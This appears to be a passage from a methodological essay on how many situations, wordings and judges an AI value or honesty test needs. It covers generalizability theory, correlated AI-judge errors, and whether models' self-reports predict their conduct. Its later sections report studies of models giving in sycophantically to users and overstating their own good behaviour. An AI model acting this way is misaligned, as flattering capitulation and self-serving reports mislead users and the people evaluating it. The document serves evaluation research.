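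More precise instructions don't necessarily solve the problem. The models agreed least on the specificity ratio, even though it is simply the number of names, dates, amounts and similar details divided by the number of words. The median count of details ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and the models' word counts ranged from about a tenth to more than twice the true number. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

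For other measures, the models seem to define the term differently. In one transcript, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the transcript 0.75 for political risk. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave it 0.00, because it didn't count them as political risk. A judge of honesty could similarly identify that Maya's adviser left out the high notes without counting the omission as dishonest.

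The models' stated confidence did not help identify the reliable scores. When both models in a pair were at or above their own median confidence, the average correlation between their scores fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Newer models agreed more on some measures. When Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 transcripts with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, the correlation between the two developers' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio, but only from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers.

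### When judges agree because they share a bias

All of these components measure disagreement, so they can't detect a mistake that every judge makes. Suppose three judges all rate cautious, hedged answers 10 points less honest than people would. The judge variance is zero and the dependability coefficient looks excellent, but the scores for those answers are too low. If one model hedges more than the others, its rank will also be too low.

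Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, chose the better of two answers in cases where the researchers had a reference verdict. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. The formula for clustered samples then gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information about the average error rate:

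n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing frontier judges from different developers didn't help much, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's own models.

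Mixing strong and weak judges helped because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong judges alone, so a tester shouldn't choose a panel only for its independence.

Asking one model repeatedly adds even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of copies of the same Qwen3 model.

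In Hardy and Kim (2026), *Knowledge without Wisdom*, 16 models rated the quality of teaching in mathematics lessons. Their ratings correlated more with one another than with trained observers' ratings. Combining the models made the ratings a worse guide to how much pupils learned, even when the researchers used only unanimous votes. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15 per cent of the error, which suggests that switching judges would have removed little of it.

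Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share a bias from similar training data. The models may also have differed from the observers because they read transcripts, while the observers watched videos. They may have agreed with each other partly because they all lacked the same information. That would still be a reason not to trust their agreement, but the remedy would be to give the models better evidence rather than retrain them.

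### What human labels add

To detect a bias that the judges share, the tester needs information from outside the panel, usually a set of answers that people have scored. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. In a value test, the tester could calculate the average difference between the judges' scores and the human scores. If these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 human-scored answers would give the average a standard error of 1.5 points. The tester needs enough human-scored answers from each model, because a shared bias can change the ranking only if it favours some models over others.

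Labels also help the tester choose between a panel and a single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best individual judge did better than the panel, because weaker judges with overlapping errors outvoted it. Without labels, the tester wouldn't know which judge was best.

Messing compared AI judges with nine people who read 50 answers about state institutions and decided which country each answer favoured. A single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 66 to 84 per cent. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised the match to 80 per cent, which beat 73 per cent of the single combinations.

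The AI judges matched the human majority on every answer in the third of the set where their verdicts varied least, but on only 55 per cent in the third where they varied most. Disagreement between judges is therefore useful for choosing which answers people should check. But checking only those answers would miss the errors that all the judges share, so people should also check a random sample.

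Human labels also contain errors. The nine people in Messing's comparison agreed only moderately with one another, although their combined verdict was fairly reliable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, and listed disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason.

Two groups of people can each rate reliably and still disagree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Ethicists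 and ordinary users might disagree just as much about whether Maya's adviser was honest, so a tester who reports that a judge agrees with people should specify which group.

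## How many situations a conclusion needs

Once a tester has estimated the variance components, they can use a decision study to work out how large the next test has to be. The size depends heavily on the claim the test has to support. In the invented honesty example, 24 dilemmas can be enough to rank models fairly well, but showing that a model fails in fewer than 1 per cent of dilemmas takes about 300.

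### Solving for the number of dilemmas

The variance components invented earlier were 4 for differences between models (m), 12 for the model-by-situation interaction (ms), 2 for the model-by-wording interaction (mp), 3 for the combination of all three (msp) and 7 for runs. If the tester wants a generalizability coefficient of 0.80, a customary target, the relative error variance can be at most 1, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80.

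Averaging divides each error component by the number of draws behind it. With S dilemmas, four wordings and one run per cell:

relative error variance = 12/S + 2/4 + 3/(4S) + 7/(4S) = 0.5 + 14.5/S

This equals 1 when S = 14.5/0.5 = 29, so each model must give 29 × 4 = 116 answers. If the effects follow bell curves, the test will order about 85 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of models correctly, compared with 62 per cent for a single rating.

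A dependability coefficient of 0.80 requires the absolute error variance to be at most 1. Absolute error variance also includes the components that shift all the models together, which are 20 for situations, 1 for wordings and 1 for the interaction between them. With S dilemmas, the total is 0.75 + 34.75/S, so the tester needs 34.75/0.25 = 139 dilemmas.

The same steps give the number of dilemmas for any target coefficient g, with P wordings and R runs:

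S = [V(ms) + V(msp)/P + V(run)/(P × R)] / [V(m) × (1 − g)/g − V(mp)/P]

The denominator is the error variance that the tester can tolerate, minus the part that extra dilemmas can't reduce. If it is zero or negative, no number of dilemmas is enough. This happens with a single wording, because V(mp)/P is then 2 and the tester can tolerate only 1. With one wording, the generalizability coefficient can't exceed 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, because every dilemma repeats that wording and its effect on each model's score doesn't average out.

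| Wordings, each used for every dilemma | Dilemmas for a generalizability coefficient of 0.80 | Dilemmas for a dependability coefficient of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 3 | 46 | No number is enough |
| 4 | 29 | 139 |
| 6 | 21 | 68 |
| 10 | 17 | 48 |

Extra runs help much less. With four wordings, increasing the runs per cell from one to ten would reduce the number of dilemmas needed from 29 to 26, but each model would have to give 1,040 answers instead of 116.

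### Giving each dilemma its own wording

The table assumes that the tester uses the same few wordings for every dilemma. If the tester words each dilemma separately, the effects of wording average out along with those of the dilemmas. With one wording and one run per dilemma, the relative error variance is (12 + 2 + 3 + 7)/S, or 24/S. The tester then needs 24 dilemmas, and each model gives 24 answers instead of 116. For a dependability coefficient of 0.80, the number falls from 139 to 46. All the models must still see the same wording of each dilemma, or score shifts that would otherwise cancel between models will add to the error.

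NCME's slides contain a smaller example of the same effect. In a writing test with three topics and two markers per topic, the coefficient is .74 if the same two people mark every topic and .76 if each topic has its own pair.

A test like this can't show how much of the error came from wording, so a tester who doesn't know the variance components yet should run a small crossed study first. A compromise is to write ten general wordings and use each one for three of 30 dilemmas. This gives a coefficient of 0.81 with 30 answers per model.

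These designs keep the number of answers low, but good dilemmas usually cost much more than answers. In the example, the components that vary within a dilemma (mp, msp and run) add up to 12, the same as V(ms). Because the two are equal, the cheapest number of wordings per dilemma is the square root of the cost of a dilemma divided by the cost of a wording. If writing and checking a dilemma costs 100 times as much as adding a wording and collecting the answers, the cheapest design has about ten wordings per dilemma and 13 or 14 dilemmas. Adding wordings cannot bring the number of dilemmas below 12, because V(ms)/S alone would then exceed 1.

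### The Spearman–Brown formula

Classical test theory has a simpler formula for the effect of a longer test. If one item has reliability ρ, the average of S comparable items has reliability

ρ(S) = Sρ / (1 + (S − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which is the decision study for a test with one facet. With a single error component E, the coefficient for S items is V(m)/(V(m) + E/S). Multiplying the top and bottom by S, then dividing both by V(m) + E, gives the formula with ρ = V(m)/(V(m) + E). The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook applies it to a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80. The reliability would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200.

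When every dilemma has its own wording, the honesty test is a one-facet test of this kind. A single rating has a coefficient of 4/28, or 0.143, and the formula gives 24 × 0.143/(1 + 23 × 0.143) = 0.80, the same as before.

The Spearman–Brown formula goes wrong when all the items share a condition that could have varied. Suppose the tester uses one wording throughout, so that the variance between models appears to be 6 instead of 4. If the remaining error variance is 22, then by the formula 15 dilemmas are enough for a coefficient of 0.80. For a claim that covers other wordings, the true coefficient with those 15 dilemmas is 4/(6 + 22/15), or 0.54.

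### Four claims that need different numbers

A coefficient of 0.80 is a reasonable target for ranking a group of models, but many conclusions about values are not rankings. The figures below all assume the invented variance components, a separate wording for each dilemma, and one run.

| Claim | Dilemmas needed |
|---|---|
| The test ranks models with a generalizability coefficient of 0.80 | 24 |
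| One model favours honesty more than another, when the true difference is 2 points (80 per cent chance of detecting it) | 95 |
| One model's honesty score is within 2 points of the reported figure (95 per cent confidence) | 45 |
| A model fails in fewer than 1 per cent of dilemmas (95 per cent confidence, no failures seen) | About 300 |

To compare two models, the tester subtracts one model's rating from the other's in each dilemma and averages the differences. Anything that shifts both ratings equally cancels out. Each difference contains the relative error of both models, so its error variance is 2 × 24 = 48, and the average over S dilemmas has a standard error of √(48/S).

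With 24 dilemmas, the standard error of the difference between two models is 1.4 points, so a difference has to reach 2.8 points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Two randomly chosen models in this example differ by only 2.3 points on average. About 62 per cent of pairs would show no significant difference, even though the test's generalizability coefficient for ranking the whole group is 0.80. A leaderboard based on the test would be roughly right overall, but many neighbouring models could be in the wrong order.

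Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of dilemmas needed. The tester needs 16 dilemmas for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, 95 for 2 points and 377 for 1 point. If the two models answered different dilemmas, detecting a 2-point difference would take 181 dilemmas for each model. If the tester used the same four wordings for every dilemma, the standard error could never fall below 1 point, so no number of dilemmas would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

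The tester can estimate the error from the spread of the differences between those two models, so they don't have to represent a population.

The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook gives a similar warning about close scores. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, each score has a standard error of 1.58 points and a margin of error of about 3.2. Two models whose scores differ by less than this may swap ranks if the benchmark is run again. The margin for the difference between their scores is wider, at 4.4 points, because both scores contain error.

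When estimating one model's level, the tester has to include the 20 units of variance between situations and the other shared shifts in the error. The standard error is √(46/S), so a margin of 2 points requires 45 dilemmas and a margin of 1 point requires 177. If a company refuses to release any model with an honesty score below 65, it couldn't tell from 45 dilemmas whether a model that scored 66 meets that threshold.

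The variance between models doesn't enter this calculation. A dependability coefficient can be high just because the group includes some very dishonest models, which doesn't make any one model's score more precise. A tester judging only one model should therefore look at the standard error. If each dilemma has its own wording, the ordinary formula correctly gives this as the standard deviation of the model's ratings divided by the square root of the number of dilemmas. An AI judge that scores all the answers would add an error that this formula doesn't include.

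### Ruling out rare failures

An average is a poor measure of rare failures. A model could have an honesty score of 80 and still occasionally advise a doctor to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient who has asked to be told.

If the model fails in a share p of all dilemmas, the chance that a random sample of n independent dilemmas contains no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05:

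(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If the tester sees no failures in 300 dilemmas, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 dilemmas without a failure. With no failures in the 24 dilemmas that rank the models well, the failure rate could still be as high as almost 12 per cent. If the tester sees one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

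The n in this formula counts independent dilemmas, so a tester can't increase it by repeating the same ones. Suppose a model always fails in 2 per cent of dilemmas and never in the rest. A sample of 24 dilemmas has a 62 per cent chance of containing none that the model fails, however many times the tester runs each one. Repeats help only if the model fails occasionally in dilemmas it usually handles well.

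The bound also applies only to dilemmas from the same source as the sample. People who try to make a model fail don't pick their requests at random, so 3,000 ordinary dilemmas without a failure are weak evidence about what those people could achieve.

### How uncertain the projections are

These calculations assume the variance components are known, but a tester has to estimate them, often from very few models. Kishore's November 2026 tutorial shows how much this can matter, though its simulated data are about AI models grading 120 learners' written requests, not about values.

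A single rating had a generalizability coefficient of only .74, even though repeated runs agreed at a median of .93. Kishore then projected the coefficient for several larger designs:

| Prompts × graders × runs | Ratings per text | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 |

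Disagreement between graders about which texts were better was the largest source of error, at 9.5 per cent of the variance, so adding a second grader helped more than having the first grader repeat the grading several times. The data are simulated, so the figures don't show that real graders behave this way.

The dependability coefficient for the largest of these designs was .90, but this estimate is very uncertain. It depends on the variance in the graders' severity, which has a wide interval, from 0.020 to 4.136, because the simulation had only three graders. With the other components unchanged, the coefficient would be .92 at the lower end of that interval and .43 at the upper end. If the true variance were at the upper end, reaching .90 would take 46 graders instead of three.

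The tutorial also shows how a bias can raise a projected coefficient. Kishore made the simulated AI graders favour longer texts. This is partly why the variance between texts was 1.089 in the AI scores but 0.871 in the human scores. The formula treats all of that variance as real differences between texts, so the bias raised the coefficient. The AI scores still met the usual standards for agreement with human raters. The bias appeared only in a separate check that compared the gap between AI and human scores with text length.

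In a value test, the variance between models, V(m), is usually the least precise estimate. In the invented G-study with ten models, the mean square for models was 1,013, with 9 degrees of freedom. If the models' universe scores are normally distributed and the other components are known, the 95 per cent interval for V(m) runs from about 1.3 to 16. A coefficient of 0.80 requires 96/V(m) separately worded dilemmas, so the number needed could be anywhere from about 7 to about 70, with a best estimate of 24.

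The estimate of V(ms) is much more precise because it draws on 200 model–situation pairs. Its interval is roughly 10 to 15. Standard errors depend only on error components like this one, so testers can project them with more confidence than they can a coefficient. With few models, it's better to plan for a margin in points than for a coefficient.

### Applying the formulas to published data

The free-text study by Amayuelas and colleagues gives enough detail for a real projection. Differences between cells (one model writing on one topic in one language) made up 12 per cent of the variance, and differences within them 88 per cent. If the aim is to tell cells apart, the average of n prompts has a reliability of

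12 / (12 + 88/n)

Dependability is 0.12 with one prompt, 0.58 with ten, 0.80 with 30 and 0.90 with 67. So the study would have needed about three times as many prompts per cell to establish dependably where one model stands on one topic in one language.

A check by Amayuelas and colleagues supports this projection. They repeatedly split the ten prompts in each cell into two sets of five, and the averages of the two sets correlated at 0.398, close to the 0.41 that the formula predicts for five prompts. Because this correlation is low, they make no claims about individual cells and rely on the average of all 11 models for each language and topic. These averages correlated at 0.870 between halves, which gives an estimate of 0.930 for ten prompts under the Spearman–Brown formula.

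The second figure may be too high. All 11 models received the same ten prompts for a given language and topic. If the team split each model's passages separately, a prompt that shifted every model's answers would usually have ended up in both halves, and its effect would look like a stable effect of the language. Results from a fresh set of prompts might then agree less well than one would expect from 0.930.

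The same data allow a rough decision study with the models as the object of measurement and topics, languages and prompts as random facets. Each model wrote 2,240 neutral passages. The model component is 0.04 per cent of the variance, and the relative error variance after averaging is about 0.065 per cent, which gives an estimated generalizability coefficient of 0.38. The estimate could be as high as 0.46, because prompts that all the models share don't affect their ranking. But the interval for the model component runs from 0.0 to 0.2 per cent, so the coefficient could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8.

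This result shows that even a very large number of answers can't compensate for tiny differences between models. It doesn't generalize to how hard it is to rank models on their values, because the neutral point removes much of each model's overall slant.

### When a few dozen situations are enough

Some conclusions need far fewer situations than projected because the effect is large. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, studied the values that appear in AI-generated pictures by giving six image generators short descriptions that didn't specify a value, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. The picture might show pupils waiting for permission to speak, or a teacher leaning in to listen to one of them.

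The team used 960 situations, 160 for each of six cultural dimensions, such as hierarchy versus equality. AI judges looked for visible evidence of each side in the generator's pictures. The score is the difference between the number of pictures that show only one side and the number that show only the other, divided by the number that show at least one. It runs from −1 to 1, and its sign shows which side the pictures lean toward.

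Lyu and colleagues tested whether 960 situations were enough by dividing them into quarters of 240, with 40 for each dimension. Six generators, six dimensions and two methods of judging give 72 directions per sample. The direction matched the full sample's in 266 of 288 cases for the quarters and 142 of 144 for halves. All the changes were on individualism and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with the unknown), where the full-sample scores were close to zero.

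The agreement is slightly inflated because each quarter is part of the full sample it is compared with. But the pattern is expected. The method that examines each picture for evidence gave hierarchy scores between −0.60 and −0.79, so all six generators leaned clearly towards equality. Forty situations are plenty to detect a lean that strong.

A weak lean takes more situations to establish. One generator, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, scored −0.065 on uncertainty avoidance with 160 situations, and the interval from −0.19 to 0.06 includes zero. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of situations, excluding zero would take about 610 situations if the true score were −0.065, more than the 503 in the whole benchmark for that dimension.

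Estimating the size of a score also takes more situations than finding its direction. In a further check on three of the generators, Lyu and colleagues produced five sets of pictures from 240 of the situations. With the same judging method and no country named in the prompt, 87 of 90 scores kept the direction found in the main results, but Ideogram's uncertainty-avoidance score ranged from 0.00 to 0.49. A tester could tell the direction of most scores from one set, but not the size of Ideogram's score on that dimension.

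The quarters also don't show whether the *ranking* of the six generators would hold. Their scores for hierarchy differ by at most 0.19, which is small compared with the error from 40 situations. All the situations were adapted from one older set of questions, so another set might give different scores.

### The same problem in schools

Educators learned how many tasks a test needs when American school reformers turned to practical assessments around 1990. Pupils would carry out science investigations, rather than only tick answers, while someone judged how well they did. Many people expected the judging to be the main weakness.

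Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, tested this with 186 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils. Each pupil did three investigations: measuring how much water paper towels absorb, identifying the electrical parts in a sealed box, and finding out whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places, and light or dark ones. Pupils' results varied greatly between investigations, and the choice of tasks was the main source of error. They found that judges could learn to score consistently, and concluded that a reliable measure of achievement in science or mathematics needs many tasks.

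That result was discouraging because practical tasks take a long time. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, estimated that a pupil might have to complete as many as 9 to 17 tasks of one to three hours each, or up to 51 hours of testing. A language model can answer 139 dilemmas in minutes, so the same statistical problem is much easier to solve for models than for children, although most of the effort then goes into writing 139 dilemmas that differ in ways that matter.

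One remedy from the school studies was to *stratify* the tasks, dividing them into types and sampling from each. This works for value tests too. In the earlier version of the honesty example, 4 of the 12 units of V(ms) arose because some models favoured honesty more in family dilemmas and others favoured it more in work dilemmas. If the claim gives family and work equal weight and exactly half of the dilemmas are of each type, those 4 units cancel out of the average. The tester then needs 20 separately worded dilemmas instead of 24 for a coefficient of 0.80.

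The researchers later qualified the 1993 result. According to the follow-up *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, Cronbach and three colleagues pointed out in 1997 that pupils typically did each task only once. A pupil who did badly with the sow bugs might be weak at that kind of investigation, or might have done better on another day. With one attempt per task, the analysis can't separate the two explanations.

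If the tester in the honesty example used one wording and one run, V(ms) would appear to be 22 instead of 12, because it would include the 3 units for msp and the 7 units of variation between runs. Most value tests that use one run per dilemma have the same weakness. A second run of each dilemma is enough to identify the 7 units that come from chance, because a language model that gets the same prompt in a new conversation normally has no memory of the first run. Repeated tasks are harder to interpret with pupils, who remember their first attempt.

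## Whether a dependable score predicts what a model does

With enough dilemmas, a tester can get a dependable honesty score, but only for the kind of test that produced it. Suppose a model strongly agrees, in every wording, language and run of a questionnaire, that people should hear the truth even when it hurts. But when Maya asks the same model to write to her brother, it falsely tells him that his singing was wonderful. The score is *reliable*, because another round of testing would give nearly the same result. It isn't a *valid* measure of the model's conduct, because a high score doesn't mean that the model will be honest when it writes to someone.

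*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a scoring method that assigns equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Its results would never change, but they would be meaningless. A generalizability coefficient would detect this problem because every model would get the same score, but it wouldn't detect the problem with the honesty questionnaire if models differ consistently in what they say about themselves.

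### How a shared bias makes a score look better

A universe score includes any bias that affects every acceptable condition. Suppose actual honesty varies between models with a variance of 4. Some models also describe themselves more flatteringly than others, by the same amount in every dilemma, and this bias is unrelated to honesty and has a variance of 4. The variance between universe scores is then 8.

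With 24 separately worded dilemmas, the relative error variance is 1. The flattery raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.80 (4/5) to 0.89 (8/9), but it lowers the correlation between the questionnaire score and actual honesty from 0.89 to 0.67. Adding dilemmas would bring the coefficient close to 1, but the correlation could never exceed 0.71. Biases shared by a panel of AI judges can also raise the coefficient while lowering the correlation.

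If every model overstated its good behavior by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but every score would be too high. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports an average bias of this kind in models' predictions of how often they would behave in certain harmful ways. The rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for capable AI agents in general.

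### Asking about traits and asking about intentions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits, then compared the answers with behaviour in four tasks. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards on some and penalties on others. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The other two tasks measured implicit social bias and whether the model's confidence in factual answers was justified.

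Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

This is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it looks, because Han and colleagues analysed each model and task separately. The variation they used came from three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, and in a value test most of that variation is error. If a model happens to rate itself slightly more agreeable in one run, there is no particular reason to expect it to be more sycophantic in a separate run. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether models that score higher on agreeableness are more sycophantic.

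Their persona experiment is more informative because it greatly changed the models' self-descriptions. An agreeable persona clearly changed a model's self-rated agreeableness but barely affected its sycophancy. A persona meant to increase self-control had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

Several of the same researchers then asked whether the earlier questions had been too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with questions about a specific action in a specific setting, based on the theory of planned behaviour from social psychology. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious, as a Big Five questionnaire might.

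They ran the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, or in two separate ones. The table gives the average correlation within each model between its stated intention (or its attitude, for factual confidence) and its behaviour:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
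| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing in either arrangement, with correlations of at most 0.07. Specific questions were clearly better predictors, at least within one conversation. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

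The sycophancy result depended on whether the questionnaire and the test were in the same conversation. The questions described a policy, such as using independent judgement, and asked how the model felt about following it. When tested in the same conversation, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to the other opinion. In a separate conversation, they gave in at least three quarters of the time. The questionnaire had evidently worked as an instruction. A company that relied on the same-conversation result would greatly overestimate how well these models resist pressure.

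The link for factual confidence remained in separate conversations, but mostly because of three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven of the others had correlations of 0.15 or less.

Some of the results within one conversation also depend on the analysis. Kocielnik and colleagues compared answers under two opposing policies with all other settings the same. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card game, fell to about zero for sycophancy, and became slightly positive for implicit bias. The negative correlations for implicit bias are therefore weak evidence that models with stronger intentions to be fair behave less fairly.

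### Comparing one model's values with its choices

Huang and colleagues compared models' scores for ten values on their questionnaire with the models' choices in 3,000 situations from Reddit posts. Each question offered four actions expressing different values, and the team counted how often a model chose each value. The scores and choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who took the same two tests. The team calls this mismatch between scores and choices a gap between knowing and acting.

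These correlations are across the ten values, so they show whether the values that models rate highly are also the ones they choose most often. They don't show whether a model that rates power higher than other models do also chooses it more often. Ten values are also few. If we treat them as a random sample, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.39 to 0.79, so the difference between models and people means little.

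The choices themselves were almost the same in every model. The ten choice frequencies correlated at 0.99 or more between any two models, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices.

The similarity between the models may partly come from the actions offered in each situation, which GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote. If the actions for security were usually better advice than the ones for power, most respondents would choose security whatever their values.

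Shen and colleagues used 206 questions from the World Values Survey. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote everyday scenarios with two actions that reflected opposite answers. For a question about the importance of family, a character might take in elderly parents or suggest a care home nearby. The team measured the models' answers in three ways: from the probability of each option's letter, from the probability of the whole answer, and from sampled text. They then asked each model to rate the actions.

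Most correlations between the answers and the ratings were 0.1 to 0.3, although two Qwen models reached about 0.4 with sampled text. Predicting these ratings is a fairly easy test for a questionnaire, since rating an action is still stating an opinion. A model might approve of taking in the parents and still advise a real user against it.

Even a strong correlation across situations can be misleading, because some situations affect all models in the same way. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this with 12 model versions on nine evaluations of behaviour. In one, they measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They also asked the model to predict those rates:

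| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

A prediction can do well by capturing only the situation component (s), that is, by identifying the subjects on which most models give in. Predicting the model-by-situation interaction (ms) requires information about the particular model. The models' answers about themselves seem to have contained little such information, since their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well.

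The same control would help interpret *AgentHabit* (2026), which recorded 23 kinds of behaviour while 14 models carried out everyday tasks. The behaviour a model named as typical of itself was its most common one 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. If most models share the same common behaviours, a model could beat chance by describing a typical AI assistant.

### Comparing models with one another

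A tester who wants to rank models needs to know whether the models that score higher on the questionnaire also behave differently. Contreras (2026) tested this directly in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote questions about habits of AI assistants, such as refusing harmless requests, in case human personality traits were the wrong ones to measure. The 25 models answered each question 30 times, which gave five traits with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

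The models also replied to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same traits. Across the models, the questionnaire scores and the human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average. For guardedness, or caution about requests, the correlation was −0.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable for this trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

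Sakhawat and colleagues also found that models' ideology scores did not predict their errors in labelling news. Kocielnik and colleagues found a strong link across models between higher self-rated neuroticism and less risk-taking in the card game. But they had only 11 models, and another trait, openness, was strongly related to implicit bias in the opposite direction to what they expected.

The correlation between stated leaning and conduct across models also depends on how much the models' leanings differ. Suppose a model's conduct is the sum of its stated leaning and other, independent influences with a standard deviation of 2 points. If stated leanings also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation is 0.71. In a group of similar models whose leanings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it is only 0.24, although a one-point difference in leaning still changes conduct by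 one point.

This may help explain the much better results in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), which compared 75 personas instead of models without personas. Scores for the same trait from different methods had an average correlation of 0.73. The personas probably differ more from one another than AI assistants all trained to be helpful do. The result suggests that the methods can agree when differences are large, but it doesn't suggest that an assistant's description of itself predicts its conduct.

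### Treating the method as a facet

A tester can include the method of measurement in the design, as with wording or language. Every model would then answer a questionnaire about honesty, choose between actions in dilemmas, and write messages or carry out tasks in which it could deceive someone.

Suppose the questionnaire and the conduct test each have a universe-score variance of 4 between models, but only 1 of the 4 is common to both. The other 3 belong to the interaction between model and method. With 24 dilemmas, the questionnaire has an error variance of 1, so its generalizability coefficient for claims about questionnaire answers is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. For claims that cover both methods, the 3 units also count as error, and the coefficient falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 1), or 0.20. Adding more dilemmas could not raise it above 0.25.

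Methods that look alike can give different results. In Contreras's study, agree-or-disagree statements and short multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Behaviour also depends on the task. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured 20 behavioural tendencies while models made their own decisions, gave advice and carried out tasks. A model's profiles in these settings correlated at 0.76 on average, but some were as low as 0.37.

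The measured match between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in dilemmas. When they let Llama 3.1 405B answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, probably because the weakest preferences dropped out. When they also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, which now made few clear choices. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model's consistency only because they allowed different answers.

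Averaging the methods makes little sense if the tester wants to know about conduct, because good questionnaire answers could offset deceptive messages in the average. It's better to treat method as a fixed facet, score each method separately, and estimate how closely the scores are related.

*Multivariate generalizability theory* does this by giving each method its own variance components and adding *covariance components*, which measure how far the effects on two methods vary together. The correlation between the models' universe scores on the questionnaire (Q) and the conduct test (C) is:

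universe-score correlation = Cov(m_Q, m_C) / √(V(m_Q) × V(m_C))

In the example, this is 1/√(4 × 4), or 0.25. The tester can estimate the covariance directly from the models' average scores if the two methods use different situations and separate conversations, because the errors are then unrelated.

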